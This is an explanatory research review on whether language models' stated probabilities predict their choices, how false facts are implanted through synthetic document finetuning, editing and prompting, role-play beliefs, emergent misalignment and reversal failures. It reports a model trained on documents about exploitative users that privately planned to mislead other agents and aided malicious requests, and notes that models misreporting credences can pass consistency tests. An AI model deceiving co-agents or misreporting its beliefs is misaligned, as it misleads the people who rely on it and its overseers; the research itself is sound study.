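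For the most capable of the nine models, the average score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weakest models scored much lower. The predictions hardly improved when Smolin and Wilder allowed two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve than the logit formula.

In the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so a researcher could save a lot of effort by asking only for a probability. Predictive power here means the score above 0.5. If the other answers together scored 0.90, the stated probability alone would score over 0.86. In weaker models, it recovered considerably less. The result for the best models is fairly encouraging for forecasting benchmarks and other tests that ask capable models for a number, since the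 number usually reflects what the models will do.

### The same choice as a threshold, a cost and a bet

Smolin and Wilder tested a stronger kind of generalisation than predicting another answer to a familiar question. They presented the same decision to the model in three ways. In one prompt, they told it to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 33.3%. In another, they said that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, they offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise.

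With a credence of p, the expected gain from the bet is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is positive when p is above one third. On the version with costs, screening has an expected cost of 1 − p and not screening has an expected cost of 2p, so screening is better above the same point. If the bet wins r points instead of two, or missing a case is r times as costly, the threshold becomes 1/(r + 1). The researchers used values of r that gave thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

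An observer who knows the threshold τ can predict decisions in a format that they have never seen the model answer. The formula becomes

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

with the same α and β for every format. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the formats and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the remaining one, for instance using kidney disease and Werewolf to predict decisions about experiments. Finally, they changed both at once. In each test, they estimated z from the model's other answers about the new case.

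For the most capable models, the predictions had an AUROC close to 1 when the researchers estimated z from other decisions. The results were similar when they estimated z from the three likelihood answers, except that predictions for Werewolf explained less of the variation. For weaker models, predictions were much less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of decision than for familiar ones.

The fitted thresholds help to explain this. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the researchers examined closely, had thresholds nearest to those in the instructions. Weaker models followed different thresholds in different formats and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet. Suppose a weak model accepts the two-to-one bet only when its credence is above 65%. It may give an event a 60% chance and still decline the bet. Anyone who knows the 65% threshold can predict this refusal, even though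 it looks like a contradiction. The model's credence guides its decision, but the model doesn't apply the instructed threshold. Alternatively, the model might be risk-averse, in which case declining could be reasonable.

The experiment covers only single decisions between two options, and many of the prompts specified how bad each mistake would be. A model that books a trip or runs a laboratory makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether inferred beliefs would predict behaviour equally well in such tasks.

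### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models tested. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small, while the best results in the later study came from newer and more capable ones. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models did clearly better under identical conditions, so we expect older models to look less coherent.

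Reasoning also affects how well a model's beliefs predict its decisions. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student had failed every course in both semesters, and the model had to decide whether to provide academic support. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a preventable dropout, so the right choice was to provide support if the probability of dropping out was at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. The model had to state its estimate of that probability and its decision in the same reply.

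When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. With step-by-step reasoning, this figure fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models but remained much higher for the smaller ones. The models' probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, which should not affect a student's chance of dropping out. After allowing for random variation, this shift averaged 0.16 to 0.24 for immediate answers, and reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

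Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action that followed from them. In models trained to answer immediately, the improvement carried over almost completely to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff, where 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. A model can therefore learn to act on its beliefs in familiar kinds of decision and still fail to when someone describes the stakes in a new way.

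The studies also differ in how strict they are. A model might always state a probability 10 percentage points higher than the one it acts on. If it states 0.55 when the market price is 0.50, it will bet on "No", and the betting test will record a contradiction. But its decisions still follow its stated probabilities perfectly, with every threshold 10 points higher, so the hidden-credence method would predict them almost without error. Pal and colleagues require the stated number to be right on the scale the model uses to decide, while the concordance index mostly requires it to put cases in the right order.

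Rounding can also cause a model to fail the first test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model has credences of 0.28 and 0.32 in two patients' diagnoses, it may state 0.3 for both but treat only the second. Its decisions then reflect a difference between the patients that its stated probabilities omit, even though the same credence guided both the statement and the decision for each patient. Random variation in the model's reasoning would have the same effect. When researchers ask for the probability and the decision in separate chats, the model may use a clue in its decision that it overlooked when it gave the probability. In the experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 described earlier, random variation in reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probability for a single case.

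Smolin and Wilder repeated this first test using the inferred credence instead of the stated probability. Capable models had an average violation below 5% on their measure. In the example with 100 patients, a 5% violation would mean that about 33% of the diagnosed patients were ill, compared with 27% of the others. The original figures of 40% and 20% would give a violation of about 17%. The result suggests that much of the earlier failure may have come from noisy answers, but doesn't prove it, because the models and most of the tasks were different. The inferred credence was also based on all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, which probably made the test easier to pass.

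### A false belief can pass

None of these results shows that the models' beliefs are true. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a certain symptom is harmless, so it gives every patient with the symptom a 0.1 chance of disease, declines to screen them and refuses bets that they are ill. Its answers agree with one another, and one hidden credence predicts them all. But if 30% of these patients are ill, the model's average Brier penalty is 0.25, the same as if it had said 0.5 for everyone, and it leaves many sick patients unscreened.

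The model would also pass both tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The first test uses the true diagnoses, but only to check whether the model's actions help predict them once we know its stated probabilities. If the mistake affects the actions and the probabilities equally, the test won't detect it. The paper accepts that a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs "in good faith". To measure accuracy, researchers must also score the inferred credences against what happened.

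A model that consistently misreports its beliefs can also pass. For example, it might always state half its real credence, saying 0.2 when it believes 0.4. Anyone who knew this could work out the real credence from the statement, so the model's action would add no information, and its choices would still shift steadily as the stated number rose. Researchers would have a better chance of noticing the misreporting if they told the model what threshold to use. If told to act at 33.3%, it would start to act when its stated probability was only 16.7%. But an honest model that applied the wrong threshold would look the same.

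### Stated reasons and the factors that predict choices

We can't tell from a model's probability estimates which facts led it to a decision. The obvious way to find out is to ask the model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared models' stated reasons with the factors that best predicted their choices.

Each problem offered two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one theme, the model had to choose which of two drugs would help patients most over five years, based on their efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. It also had to name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, with and without extended reasoning.

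Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each attribute from 400 problems per theme, then used the weights to predict choices in 100 new problems. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, which adds 2 in its favour, and drug B is two levels better on safety, which adds 3. If the drugs are otherwise equal, they would predict that the model chooses B and identify safety as the factor that drove the choice.

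The weights predicted 80.4% of choices in the new problems, but the attribute the model named as its reason matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Some of these disagreements mean little, because two attributes may matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, the stated and inferred reasons differed 42% of the time. In the quarter where one attribute clearly dominated, they still differed 11% of the time.

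Freedman and Toni tested which reason was a better guide to the model's choice by taking 314 cases in which the two differed and removing one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%.

The weights might represent beliefs about which attributes improve patients' health or preferences that have little to do with the stated goal, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Freedman and Toni claim only that the models behave as if they had "superficial beliefs", meaning stable patterns in how they choose. Asking a capable model how likely an outcome is seems to predict its next decision better than asking why it made its last one, though the evidence for the two methods comes from different models and tasks.

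## Does changing a model's belief change its behaviour?

A credence inferred from some of a model's answers can predict its other decisions, but this doesn't prove that the credence causes them. A more direct test is to change a belief and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers can also change the behaviour, by training a model or having it play a character, and look for a change in belief.

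To change a model's belief, researchers usually implant a claim they know to be false, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Using a false claim lets them trace where it has an effect. If the model writes code for an oven and sets it to 450°F, the number almost certainly comes from the implanted claim, whereas it could have copied 350°F from a recipe without any general belief about cakes. A false claim also makes a truth probe easier to interpret, because a probe that scores "cakes bake at 450°F" as true can't be tracking the truth.

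Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a model. Early tests mostly checked whether the edited model could recall the new fact. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues examined "ripple effects", the simple logical consequences of an edit. For instance, if an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model should also place the museum in Italy.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for much more distant effects. They measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pre-training. A deep belief should affect how the model does related tasks, survive challenges and have an internal representation like that of a genuine fact.

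### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts of four grades of plausibility and implanted them in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
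| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

They wrote several paragraphs about a world in which each false claim was true, because a single false claim leaves many questions open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

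The simplest method was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a model receives before a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. The second method, AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights directly. It treats part of the network as a store that links subjects to objects, and replaces the object linked to a subject with a different one, for example "350°F" with "450°F".

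The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. At about 500 tokens each, the documents contained roughly 20 million tokens about a single claim.

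### From ovens to exoplanets

One test gave the model a practical task in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a recipe for the cake claim. Another asked about a consequence without mentioning the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The last asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that combines several guesses. An example is a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

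Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the implanted claims in all three tests, although much less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. A false belief about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often changed one statement of a fact but not what the model inferred from that fact.

Some of this spread may not be inference. Fine-tuning on one subject makes a model bring it up where it is barely relevant. A model fine-tuned on the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence cited the invented research when a user asked which courses a finance degree should require. The model may have reasoned from the claim, or it may have mentioned it only because it had seen so many documents about it. The researchers reduced this effect by adding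 the web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model did not have to predict. Fine-tuned models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did. The oven code is better evidence of a belief, because any such program needs a temperature.

Models used an implanted claim more widely when the documents they were trained on were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct instructions, down to simple paraphrases of one text. The resulting models answered direct questions about the claim almost as well but used it much less in indirect ones. A developer who tested an implanted fact only by asking about it directly would not notice the difference. Similarly, varied training routes helped the taxi models more with detours than with ordinary trips.

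### What survives a challenge

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in several ways. They told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

When warned about false training, prompted models often abandoned the implanted claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, though they had rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model gave the real result, but the fine-tuned model repeated the invented one, 52% to 48%.

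A model that abandons a claim when challenged may have believed it beforehand. Someone who learned a fact from one source should become less confident when told that the source is unreliable. The fine-tuned models accepted the implanted claims much less often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A search result that supported the false claim moved the original model toward it about as easily.

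More reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one transcript on baking cakes, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still concluded that 450°F was best. Models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training may not have taught the models to question beliefs they already hold.

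A model fine-tuned to believe a false fact might only be pretending to believe it. To test this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true, and compared it with fine-tuned models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and false events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the fine-tuned models. This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning did more than make the models willing to pretend.

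The egregious claims gave mixed results. The model trained on the false inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but marked it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. It would be misleading to say simply that this model believes the law or that it doesn't, because whether it answers using the false law or the true one depends on the task. To predict what it will do in a new situation, we would need to know which of these tasks the situation resembles.

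The original model's probabilities partly predicted such failures. The higher the probability it had assigned to the false answers, the more successfully fine-tuning implanted the claim. This relationship explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

### Where the probes part

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Both prompting and synthetic document finetuning had high success rates, except on the egregious claims. By this measure, the prompted models had accepted the claims they later gave up when challenged.

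As with the long conversations about chakras, we can't tell from the probe whether the prompt changed that instance's belief or only what it would say.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. Because half the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising material from the recent training.

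This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated before it. As far as a linear probe can detect, the model represented the falsehoods it missed, which were highly plausible, in the same way as genuine facts.

But Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the fact. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe partly relied on features of the activations that distinguish normal things from unusual ones. Similarly, a person can remember that a fact surprised them and still believe it. However, a sufficiently capable model might notice the difference and start to doubt the fact.

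### Facts that a model takes from its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents about each, then trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document when the tag before it contained the relevant fact. They tested the model by putting facts it had not seen in training inside the tag.

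The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the false fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with the false fact too, but it almost always said the fact came from the prompt.

The trained model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on a single fact at drawing out consequences and making Fermi estimates, except on facts dated after the training cutoff, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. It also retracted claims much more often than the single-fact models when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

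Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it would make more likely in the output, to look for hidden disbelief. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from its prompt. In the trained model, they were no more prominent for false facts than for true ones. The trained model's activations showed no sign of disbelief, even though it backed down when challenged. This suggests that a model can accept a claim without holding it firmly, so challenging a model may measure how firmly it holds a claim more than whether it believes it.

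Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source in its answer or reasoning. The belief rate rose again, and on some tests it matched that of ordinary synthetic document finetuning. But this training rewards nearly the same thing the belief rate measures, so the model may have come to treat the fact as its own knowledge, or it may only have learned not to mention the tag. Sutradhar and Roger accept that the training makes their behavioural results harder to trust.

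They also found that implanting a single fact can damage other beliefs. Models fine-tuned on one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". The model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of this ability. An experimenter who implants one belief and sees behaviour change therefore can't assume that the other beliefs stayed the same.

### Playing a character without sharing its beliefs

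Training can also change what a model says without implanting a belief. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations that asserted a false claim, but with a system prompt that called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer gave answers that fitted the claim. Training on synthetic documents that merely opened with a warning that they were false still implanted all but the egregious claims. The instruction to pretend seems to have mattered more than the information that the claim was false.

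In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied pretence of this kind with 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They paired these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since all of these statements are false, a probe that tracks only truth should give similar results for the two kinds.

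The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into character in several ways. Some prompts described the character, while others included up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes answers that fit the description. The trained model first learns to prefer these answers to its own, then learns to describe itself as the character.

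The models played the character convincingly. With a descriptive prompt, Llama gave the character's identity every time, and the version fine-tuned on 300 answers did so 98% of the time. To test whether the model believed the character's claims, the researchers wrote one of the character's false statements into the model's side of a conversation and replied that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the statement.

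The model fine-tuned on 300 answers defended the false statements only 14% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 35% of the time. It defended true statements that Darwin would also have accepted 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. It often kept speaking as Darwin while withdrawing a false claim.

The probe readings were consistent with this. Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning on 300 answers raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements true both then and now. The false beliefs scored well above 0 even before fine-tuning, perhaps because beliefs that people once held tend to sound plausible.

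Open Character Training had a much larger effect on behaviour. The model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. It defended the matched falsehoods only 14% of the time. Its rate of denying modern truths that the character would have rejected was 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's. At the layer where the researchers trusted their probes most, probe scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.20 more than those for the matched falsehoods. There was no such rise after ordinary fine-tuning.

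This looks like the start of a change in belief, but the evidence for that is less clear than the evidence for a change in behaviour. The probe readings for modern truths fell when the researchers fitted a new probe to the trained model, but not when they used the original probe. A new probe may be necessary, because training can move the direction that separates true statements from false ones. But using a new probe also makes it harder to tell whether the model changed its assessment of a statement or only how it encodes that assessment.

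A statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether a model would defend that statement when challenged. In the models fine-tuned on 300 answers, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements with a fairly low probe score to 27% for those with a fairly high one. The average correlation was 0.21.

### Emergent misalignment and what a model treats as true

Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained models on bad medical advice, which contains nothing about history or politics. The Llama model then gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none.

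Its truth readings changed much more than they had under role-play. Readings for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by an average of 0.28 on the probe's scale, while readings for neutral statements hardly changed. In Qwen3 8B, the rise was 0.15.

The table compares the behaviour of the three trained versions of Llama.

| Training | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
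|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover characters' historical beliefs, while the third covers 13 categories of false statement, most of them related to misalignment. So the comparison doesn't show that bad medical advice implants beliefs more effectively than character training does. The amount of training wasn't responsible for the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models trained on a character with the same method and number of examples still changed less than the misaligned models.

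Bad medical advice contains false claims, so some change in belief would not be very surprising. But a model trained on insecure computer code, which makes no claims about history, showed the same strong rise for false statements about historical atrocities. It seems that training a model to behave differently can change which statements its activations mark as true, even on subjects the training never mentions.

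It is less certain that this is a change in belief. The misaligned Llama model defended false claims 56% of the time but ordinary truths only 35% of the time, whereas models without this training defended truths more often. If the model defended whatever it believed, we would expect it to defend obvious truths at least as often as false claims. It may instead tend to defend offensive claims in particular. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that the probes may be measuring how coherent or likely a statement seems rather than belief. In some categories, the model's behaviour changed but its probe readings hardly did.

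### Beliefs about the people who use AI

*Social Priors* also implants beliefs, but about people's motives instead of isolated facts. The researchers generated four sets of about 12,000 documents that described the same uses of AI chatbots. The sets differed only in the users' main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves by legitimate means, or just completing a task. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

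The models came to endorse the descriptions they had read, and a truth probe fitted to the original model scored those descriptions above the alternatives. Even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens, the model endorsed the documents' description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web pages alone.

The new beliefs affected how the models treated people. When asked about harmless requests, the model trained on exploitative users saw bad intentions behind 78% of them, while the other models did so for 2% or fewer. The models also played a trust game, in which they had $10 and could send any whole-dollar amount to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the model trained on exploitative users sent a person an average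 of $0.08. It sent an average of $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so its distrust was mostly of people rather than of the gamble.

But the model's forecasts didn't always explain its choices. In one test, the other player was a chatbot user who had been generous in ten earlier exchanges. The version trained on helpful users and the version trained on exploitative users both expected to get back about $15 if they sent the full $10, so sending it all would have maximised their expected earnings. The first sent about $8.60 and the second only $3.70. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, and gave no record of the other player, the version trained on exploitative users sent much less than the version trained on helpful users ($1.10 against $3.40), even though it expected slightly more back ($13.20 against $12.60).

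The researchers asked for the forecast and the transfer in separate calls, so the model's belief when it chose the transfer may have differed from its forecast. If the two matched, the training must have changed something besides the expected return, such as how much weight the model gave to the other player's gain.

Its other behaviour also suggests a change in more than belief. It helped with malicious requests more than any of the other models did, and with harmless requests less, although a model that suspects its users should presumably be more careful with dangerous requests. In a simulated fishery, four copies of the original model could sustain the fish stock for a year, but when the researchers added one copy of the distrustful model, the fish ran out in all 15 runs. In its first month, the distrustful model always made private plans to mislead the others. A belief that other people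 are exploitative might explain taking fish before someone else does, but it doesn't by itself explain the deception.

The documents may also have described AI systems behaving badly, and the model may have copied them. The researchers therefore generated a new set of documents that left out such descriptions as far as possible. The model trained on this set still distrusted people and caused the fishery to collapse. Training on documents about exploitative people was apparently enough to make the model act more exploitatively, so its behaviour can't be attributed to the implanted belief alone.

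## Why can a model with accurate beliefs still act badly in new situations?

Beliefs are only part of what produces an action, so even a model with accurate beliefs can act badly.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to help with prescriptions, and the model has learned from textbooks that ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, can cause a persistent cough. A doctor asks what might be causing a patient's cough. The model might fail to recall ramipril, because the textbooks started with the drug and the question starts with the cough. It might name ramipril as the likely cause and then renew the prescription anyway. Or it might renew the prescription because changing a drug takes time and training has left it aiming for short consultations. Reminding the model of the drug's side effects would help only if it had failed to recall them.

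### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

A language model that learns a fact in one order may be unable to recall it in the reverse order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", along with paraphrases in the same order. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, as in training, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. Larger models, more data, and training on other facts in both orders didn't help.

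GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given only her name. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic.

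The way models learn helps to explain this. Training on a sentence that gives the name "Uriah Hawthorne" and then a description makes the description more probable after the name, but it doesn't train the model to predict the name from the description. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with a version in which the model first sees the sentence with some words hidden. After ordinary training, the model answered almost no reversed questions correctly. Hiding words raised accuracy to between 16.7% and 99.5% across three sets of facts, but accuracy fell to zero if the researchers never hid the item that the reversed question asked for.

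Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. A linear probe couldn't use the change in activations between two facts to tell whether they were reverses of each other or unrelated. So a model may answer both questions correctly without using a single belief for both, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the problem to word order, not to a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

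The problem is much smaller in recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the part of the article that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The researchers then asked about the stored facts without showing the article. When GPT-5 answered immediately, it recalled 82.9% of them in the article's order and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, recall rose by 12 percentage points in the article's order and 19 in reverse, which reduced the gap between the two from 9 points to 2.

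Obscurity, as well as order, makes stored facts hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely read pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for popular pages.

On multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. However, the answer options also give the model the names it needs to use the fact in its original direction. For example, if a question asks which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a model given "Oasis" as an option can check where Oasis first played. Reasoning might help in the same way, by letting the model list some bands and check each one.

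Predicting a model's behaviour requires knowing which facts it can recall in the situation it will face. If an agent has to recognise a danger from its warning signs, a test that names the danger and asks for the signs could make the agent seem better prepared than it is.

### Working out the right action and taking another

A model can also recall everything it needs, work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this knowing–doing gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a simple game. A model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several buttons, each of which gives random rewards with a different average. To do well, it has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as pressing the ones that have given the highest rewards so far.

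The researchers had Gemma 2 27B use a standard method called upper confidence bound. Each button gets a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score. Gemma had to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them.

Gemma's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when they did, it mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) instead of the best button overall (21%). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%, but with either number, Gemma usually didn't follow its correct calculations.

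The model seems to fail mainly because it tries too few new buttons. When Schmied and colleagues had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. Training smaller versions on the rewards they received also helped, and adding a small reward for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. These models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't test the leading models of the time.

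### Measuring the belief–action gap

Gemma wrote down its calculation, so the contradiction was easy to see. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure contradictions between an agent's actions and its unstated beliefs. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a 9×9 text grid to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 steps from 200 attempts.

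To judge whether a move is reasonable given a model's beliefs and values, researchers need to estimate both. Okcu and colleagues trained probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes' outputs gave a probability q(s) for each possible state s. They estimated the model's values with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's values from its choices. They assigned each state a value, assumed that the model tends to move to states with high values, and adjusted the values to make its actual moves as probable as possible.

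Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let E be the average over states, weighted by q(s). The expected regret of the model's action a* is

Δ = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a*)],

which compares a* with the best action in each possible state. This loss has two parts. The belief–action gap is

R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a*)],

the value the model loses by not taking the action that is best given its own estimated beliefs and preferences. The rest is the value of knowing the state,

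I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)].

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.8 to being in state A and 0.2 to being in state B.

| | State A (0.8) | State B (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going left | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Going right | 4 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Best move if it knew the state | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |

If the agent goes right, its expected regret is 9.2 − 4.4 = 4.8. Of this, 8.0 − 4.4 = 3.6 is the belief–action gap, because going left was better given what the agent believed. The other 9.2 − 8.0 = 1.2 comes from not knowing the state, and the agent would have had that much expected regret even if it had gone left.

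The gap measures whether the agent's action is consistent with its belief, not whether the belief is accurate, so it doesn't depend on which state the agent is really in. If the agent is in state B, going right is the better move, but the gap is still 3.6. If it goes left in state B, it gets 0 when it could have had 6, yet the gap is zero because it acted sensibly on its belief.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves that gpt-oss-20b made when forced to answer immediately with those it made after reasoning.

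| Average over all steps | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the probed belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by about 43%, and by a similar proportion on the steps where all the probes were correct. But the probed belief became less precise. In states the probes hadn't seen during training, they identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning seems to have made the model's actions more consistent without making its belief about its position more precise.

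The model may not have become less certain, though. After a long piece of reasoning, the last activations might mostly represent the chosen move and contain less about position, especially since the model can still read the grid in its prompt. When the researchers asked the model about its surroundings during reasoning, its answers were about 83% accurate before and after its preferred move stopped changing, and they became slightly more certain.

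The estimate of what the model wanted is a more serious weakness. The fitted values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves from new states when it reasoned first and 29.2% when it didn't, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A move that counts as a loss under these values may therefore be the one the model preferred. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so the gap may have fallen partly because the values fitted after reasoning described the model's choices better.

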